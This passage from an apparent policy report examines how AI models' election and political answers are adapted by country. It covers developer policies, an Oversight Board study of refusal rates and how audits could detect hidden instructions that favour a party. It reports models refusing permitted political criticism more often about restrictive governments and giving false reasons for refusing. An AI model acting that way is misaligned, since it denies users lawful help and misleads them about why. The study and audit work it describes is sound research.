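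Under this design, the developer must decide how much space each party deserves. A 300-word answer that treats fifteen parties equally has 20 words for each. Giving space in proportion to seats in parliament would make the answer more readable but would favour incumbents. Tisza had no seats in the Hungarian parliament before it won the 2026 election, so it would have got no space under that rule. Local elections add work, because the developer would need the positions of parties that exist in only one town. The design also fails where the government decides who may stand. Cambodia's supreme court dissolved the main opposition party in 2017, and an assistant that balanced the remaining parties would have left out the government's strongest challenger.

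Finally, the developer can build a national version with the country's government. A ministry might supply official documents, approve the sources and write sample answers for further training. The Dutch voter would probably get the right election date and a good explanation of how to vote. If she asked about nurses, she might get the health ministry's account of staffing, written under ministers who want to be re-elected. An independent electoral commission or a board with members from every party could choose the sources instead. This would reduce the conflict of interest, though new parties might have no seat on the board.

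### What developers promise

OpenAI's *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (6 February 2026) contains the most specific published rules on adaptation. The company promises that localisation may change ChatGPT's language or tone but not the substance or balance of the facts. When a law forces ChatGPT to leave something out, it must tell the user what type of information is missing and why, without revealing the information itself. It must also identify anything added. OpenAI was then testing a version for students in Estonia that uses the local curriculum, and was exploring pilots with other countries.

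This policy combines a global standard with exceptions for national law. The disclosure rule would give users the kind of notice that Filipino voters got about the port, although a determined government could ban the notice too. The promise about substance clearly forbids giving Latvian and Russian speakers different facts about the war in Ukraine, but it gives little guidance on how to describe fifteen Dutch parties, because there is no original answer in another country to compare with.

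The promise also covers only products that OpenAI offers directly to consumers, such as ChatGPT. If a ministry ran its own assistant on an OpenAI model, the company's broader prohibitions, including those on manipulation and on eroding participation in civic processes, would still apply, but the rule on the balance of facts might not. A government that wanted an assistant that favoured it would therefore have a reason to run its own.

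OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains the company's public rules for how its models should behave. OpenAI pledges never to use hidden instructions in ChatGPT to intentionally compromise objectivity. Users can still override the default of objectivity by explicitly asking for a particular point of view. OpenAI also concedes that its models do not yet fully follow the rules, partly because training can teach unintended behaviour.

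In Brazil, these principles had to work alongside a strict legal ban on voting advice. OpenAI told the electoral court that it complies through several layers of general safeguards rather than a single filter made for elections. Oddly, this means that if ChatGPT declines to recommend a candidate because of its worldwide rules, the user needn't see a notice, since nothing was removed under Brazilian law.

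The plan also describes OpenAI's test for political bias, which uses about 500 prompts on 100 topics. Another model grades the answers for five faults: dismissing the user's view, amplifying it, expressing political opinions as the model's own, covering legitimate views unevenly and refusing without good reason. OpenAI estimates that fewer than 0.01% of the ChatGPT answers it sampled showed signs of bias. ITS Rio, however, found that 91% of ChatGPT's answers to its election questions in May ranked candidates. The results probably differ mostly because the two tests looked for different things. Ordinary conversations are rarely about elections, and OpenAI's five faults don't include ranking candidates, so a company can do well by its own definition of neutrality and still break a country's law.

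Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (April 2026) describes training Claude to give different political viewpoints equal depth and rigour, and reinforcing this with hidden instructions in every conversation on the company's website. Anthropic checks the result with prompts from across the political spectrum. A model that defended one position at length and gave the opposing one a single sentence would score badly. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 95% and Sonnet 4.6 scored 96%. Anthropic has published the method and the data, so others can repeat the test, but comparing answers on opposing positions is a poor check for a country with fifteen parties, because a model could score perfectly without ever mentioning the Dutch Christian Democrats, for example.

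Google's *We're committed to supporting democratic processes around the world* sets a similar aim for the company's AI tools, which should be neutral and offer a range of perspectives when someone asks for an opinion. The Brazilian plan adds that Gemini should do this on subjective topics unless the user requests a particular viewpoint, and notes that Gemini's answers may still contain biased views from the training text. This approach is very different from the preset refusals of 2024, and Dutch voters are probably better off with it.

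None of these policies explains how to balance a particular country's parties. The companies adapt practical information much more readily, starting with their home market. *How we’re supporting the 2026 U.S. midterm elections* (Richardson, 2026) describes how Google gives American users polling locations and registration deadlines from state and local governments. Anthropic planned banners with links to trusted voting information for the United States and Brazil. According to OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026), ChatGPT gives American users information compiled with election officials and shows live vote counts for the United States and Brazil. Voters elsewhere mostly depend on web search, which is more likely to turn up an old polling date. Giving them accurate practical information would be the least controversial form of adaptation, since no party can fairly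 object to a correct polling date.

The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* notes that DeepSeek, like its American competitors, tells users not to break local laws. That instruction reveals little about how its models handle politics. *We Need Ongoing Monitoring of AI and Political Information* (Metaxa and Engler, 2026) reports that Chinese models such as DeepSeek refuse about a third of prompts on topics politically sensitive in China. The Oversight Board compared DeepSeek directly with American models and found a smaller difference than one would expect from Chinese censorship alone.

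### Asking ten models to criticise governments

The Oversight Board published the study on 16 July 2026, according to the Associated Press' *AI chatbots at risk of fueling government restrictions on online speech* (2026). The Board is the body of outside experts that rules on disputed content on Facebook, Instagram and Threads. Meta funds it through an independent trust, and one of the tested models was Meta's.

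In March 2026, researchers put seven types of request to ten models from six companies. Two asked for political criticism, one as a protest flyer and the other as a satirical poem. Three asked for a yes-or-no opinion on whether a leader or institution was doing a good job, deserved support or deserved protest. The last two asked for a justification of violence and for violent satire. The researchers made each type of request about four targets, such as the head of state or the government in general, in each of ten places, and repeated everything five times. Of the 14,000 requests, 13,524 produced a usable answer.

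Of the ten places, Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey actively punish criticism of the authorities. Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States do not. All requests were in English and came from an internet address in Australia, where making such a flyer is legal.

On average, the models refused to write 14% of the flyers and poems about the permissive places and 34% of those about the restrictive ones. The Board gives separate figures for eight models:

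| Model | Refused, permissive places | Refused, restrictive places |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 16% | 59% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 7% | 35% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4% | 30% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1% | 30% |
| Llama 4 Maverick (Meta) | 0% | 30% |
| GPT-5.2 | 23% | 24% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | 0% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 0% | 0% |

DeepSeek's models were about as reluctant to criticise restrictive governments as Meta's and one of Google's, so Chinese censorship can't explain the general pattern. Google's two models behaved very differently, although the company faces the same governments with both, so a single company policy is an unlikely cause, at least at Google.

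Taiwan doesn't fit the pattern. It strongly protects free speech, but the models refused requests about it more often than requests about one of the restrictive countries, and Anthropic's two models refused most. Taiwan's law can't explain these refusals, but the models may have learned to treat anything connected with Taiwan's dispute with China as sensitive.

The models' stated reasons for refusing were often false. In all five attempts, Claude Sonnet 4 declined to make a flyer against Xi Jinping, the Saudi crown prince or the king of Thailand, sometimes claiming that it made no such material about any political leader. But it made all five flyers against Donald Trump and all five against King Charles. Gemini 3 Pro cited Thailand's law against insulting the monarchy, although the user was in Australia. DeepSeek-V3 refused a flyer against the Saudi government partly on the grounds that it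 might violate "international norms regarding interference in sovereign states", but the non-intervention rule doesn't stop an Australian from printing a flyer.

Results on the opinion questions were more mixed. The models declined to answer 41% of the time for both groups of places. When they did answer, they were more likely to recommend supporting the permissive governments, but also more likely to advise against protesting the restrictive ones. Risk to the user seems to explain part of the advice against protesting. The models' reasoning mentioned risk in 57% of the 232 answers against protesting a restrictive government, compared with 12% of the 145 answers against protesting a permissive one. Both DeepSeek models always advised against protesting Chinese authorities. The models refused 94% of requests involving violence for the permissive places and 92% for the restrictive ones.

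The Board can't tell whether training text, safety training or deliberate restrictions caused these differences. It tested the models outside the companies' consumer apps and switched off the hosting services' extra filters, so ChatGPT or Gemini might behave differently. It also didn't vary the user's language or location, and it asked the models for criticism, not voting advice.

Even so, the findings matter for elections because many citizens vote from abroad. Claude Sonnet 4 declined four of five requests for a flyer against President Erdoğan of Turkey. A Turkish opposition volunteer in Berlin would therefore probably have got less help than an American there campaigning against Trump, even though German law allows both flyers. An assistant can extend a government's speech restrictions to users abroad even if the developer hasn't built a local version and the government hasn't asked for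 anything.

The Board wants companies to disclose government requests that affect their models, publish a policy on demands that conflict with human rights law, and tell users when a law or government pressure has shaped an answer. It also wants them to look for restrictions their models have learned by accident. OpenAI's notice about legal omissions wouldn't reveal those, because OpenAI may not know they exist.

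### Whose idea of balance?

Any global standard for political answers reflects some country's politics, and for most assistants that country is the United States. Universal public health insurance is contested there, so an even-handed assistant gives both sides. If a Dutch voter asked about health care and got a long case against compulsory insurance, they would be hearing an argument that hardly any Dutch party makes.

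The American government also has its own view of what counts as bias. The White House's AI adviser, David Sacks, publicly accused Anthropic of pushing liberal ideology, according to Fortune (2025). Calvert (2026) reports in *Chilling Political Dissent* that in July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission, which protects American consumers, proposed a policy statement against AI companies that secretly train models to give ideologically distorted answers to factual questions. If companies respond by changing their models everywhere, an American political dispute will affect what assistants tell voters in Warsaw.

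Local adaptation avoids some of this but can help whoever is in power. Governments write the laws an assistant has to follow, and in many countries they also control much of the news it draws on. Fortune (2026) describes a study in *Nature* that found Chinese state media in AI training data and evidence that it influences answers about China. The article adds that GPT-4o and Claude Opus gave answers friendlier to the Chinese government in Chinese than in English. Metaxa and Engler report more broadly that prompts in the languages of countries with less press freedom tend to produce answers more supportive of the regime. Telling an assistant to prefer local sources would probably improve its answers in the Netherlands but make them more pro-government in Cambodia.

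An assistant's political answers should reflect each country's parties, issues and voting rules, but its standard of accuracy and willingness to criticise should be the same everywhere. This lets a developer avoid the worst problems of both uniform and fully localised answers. The developer can check for consistency by swapping the names in a request. If the assistant will write a satirical poem about the opposition leader, it should also write one about the president.

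This works well in a country with free elections. Elsewhere the developer has to decide whether to mention a banned party, and either decision favours one side. Sorting countries into free and unfree ones is also a political judgement. The Oversight Board relied partly on ratings by Freedom House, an American organisation. If a company used the same ratings to decide which laws to ignore, a government with a bad rating would surely call it foreign interference. The complaint would fail under the non-intervention rule unless a state was behind the decision, but the government could still block the assistant, and its citizens would then lose the uncensored answers too.

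### Does adaptation make interference easier to prove?

A company that adapts its assistant's political answers to each country shows that it controls those answers, but this doesn't make a state responsible for them. Adaptation does change the evidence about where a bias came from. When a global model favours Fidesz, the developer can plausibly blame the training text, unless somebody wrote an instruction that applies only in Hungary.

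How damaging the instruction is depends on its content. Suppose investigators find one of these lines in an assistant's hidden instructions:

- "For Dutch users, compare every party in the national voting guides." This is good evidence that the developer was trying to correct a skew.
- "For Hungarian users, do not discuss the pensioners' extra payments." This is ambiguous. The developer may have wanted to stop the assistant repeating false claims, or someone may have wanted to bury an issue that hurt one party. Investigators would need to know who asked for the line and why.
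- "For undecided Hungarian users, recommend Fidesz." This shows a purpose. If foreign officials ordered it, the verdict would be the same as for the secret order to favour a candidate abroad.

A finding of intervention is less likely if the assistant follows the target state's own law. Brazil could hardly accuse the United States of making an assistant withhold answers that Brazil's own electoral court had ordered withheld. This protection covers only the restrictions the state has consented to. Publishing the assistant's instructions for that country also helps, since it removes the secrecy.

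A developer that never adapts its answers also invites criticism. If the Dutch government sent its audit to the American government and the developer could correct the skew with a few lines of text, inaction would be harder to excuse. That would strengthen a claim under the proposed duty to prevent harm, though the harm would be no easier to show.

The tools that make local answers fairer also make a secret order easier to carry out. An instruction confined to one country won't show up in audits run from another. Metaxa and Engler recommend continuous monitoring, and their own system sends the same questions to models every week. It found that GPT-5 refused more often on abortion while the Texas legislature debated a bill on abortion medication, then returned to normal a week later. They don't claim to know the cause. To catch an election instruction, monitors would have to send their questions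 from the country concerned and through the consumer app. If the developer also published each country's instructions with the date of every change, investigators could start with any sudden shift in the answers that had no matching entry.
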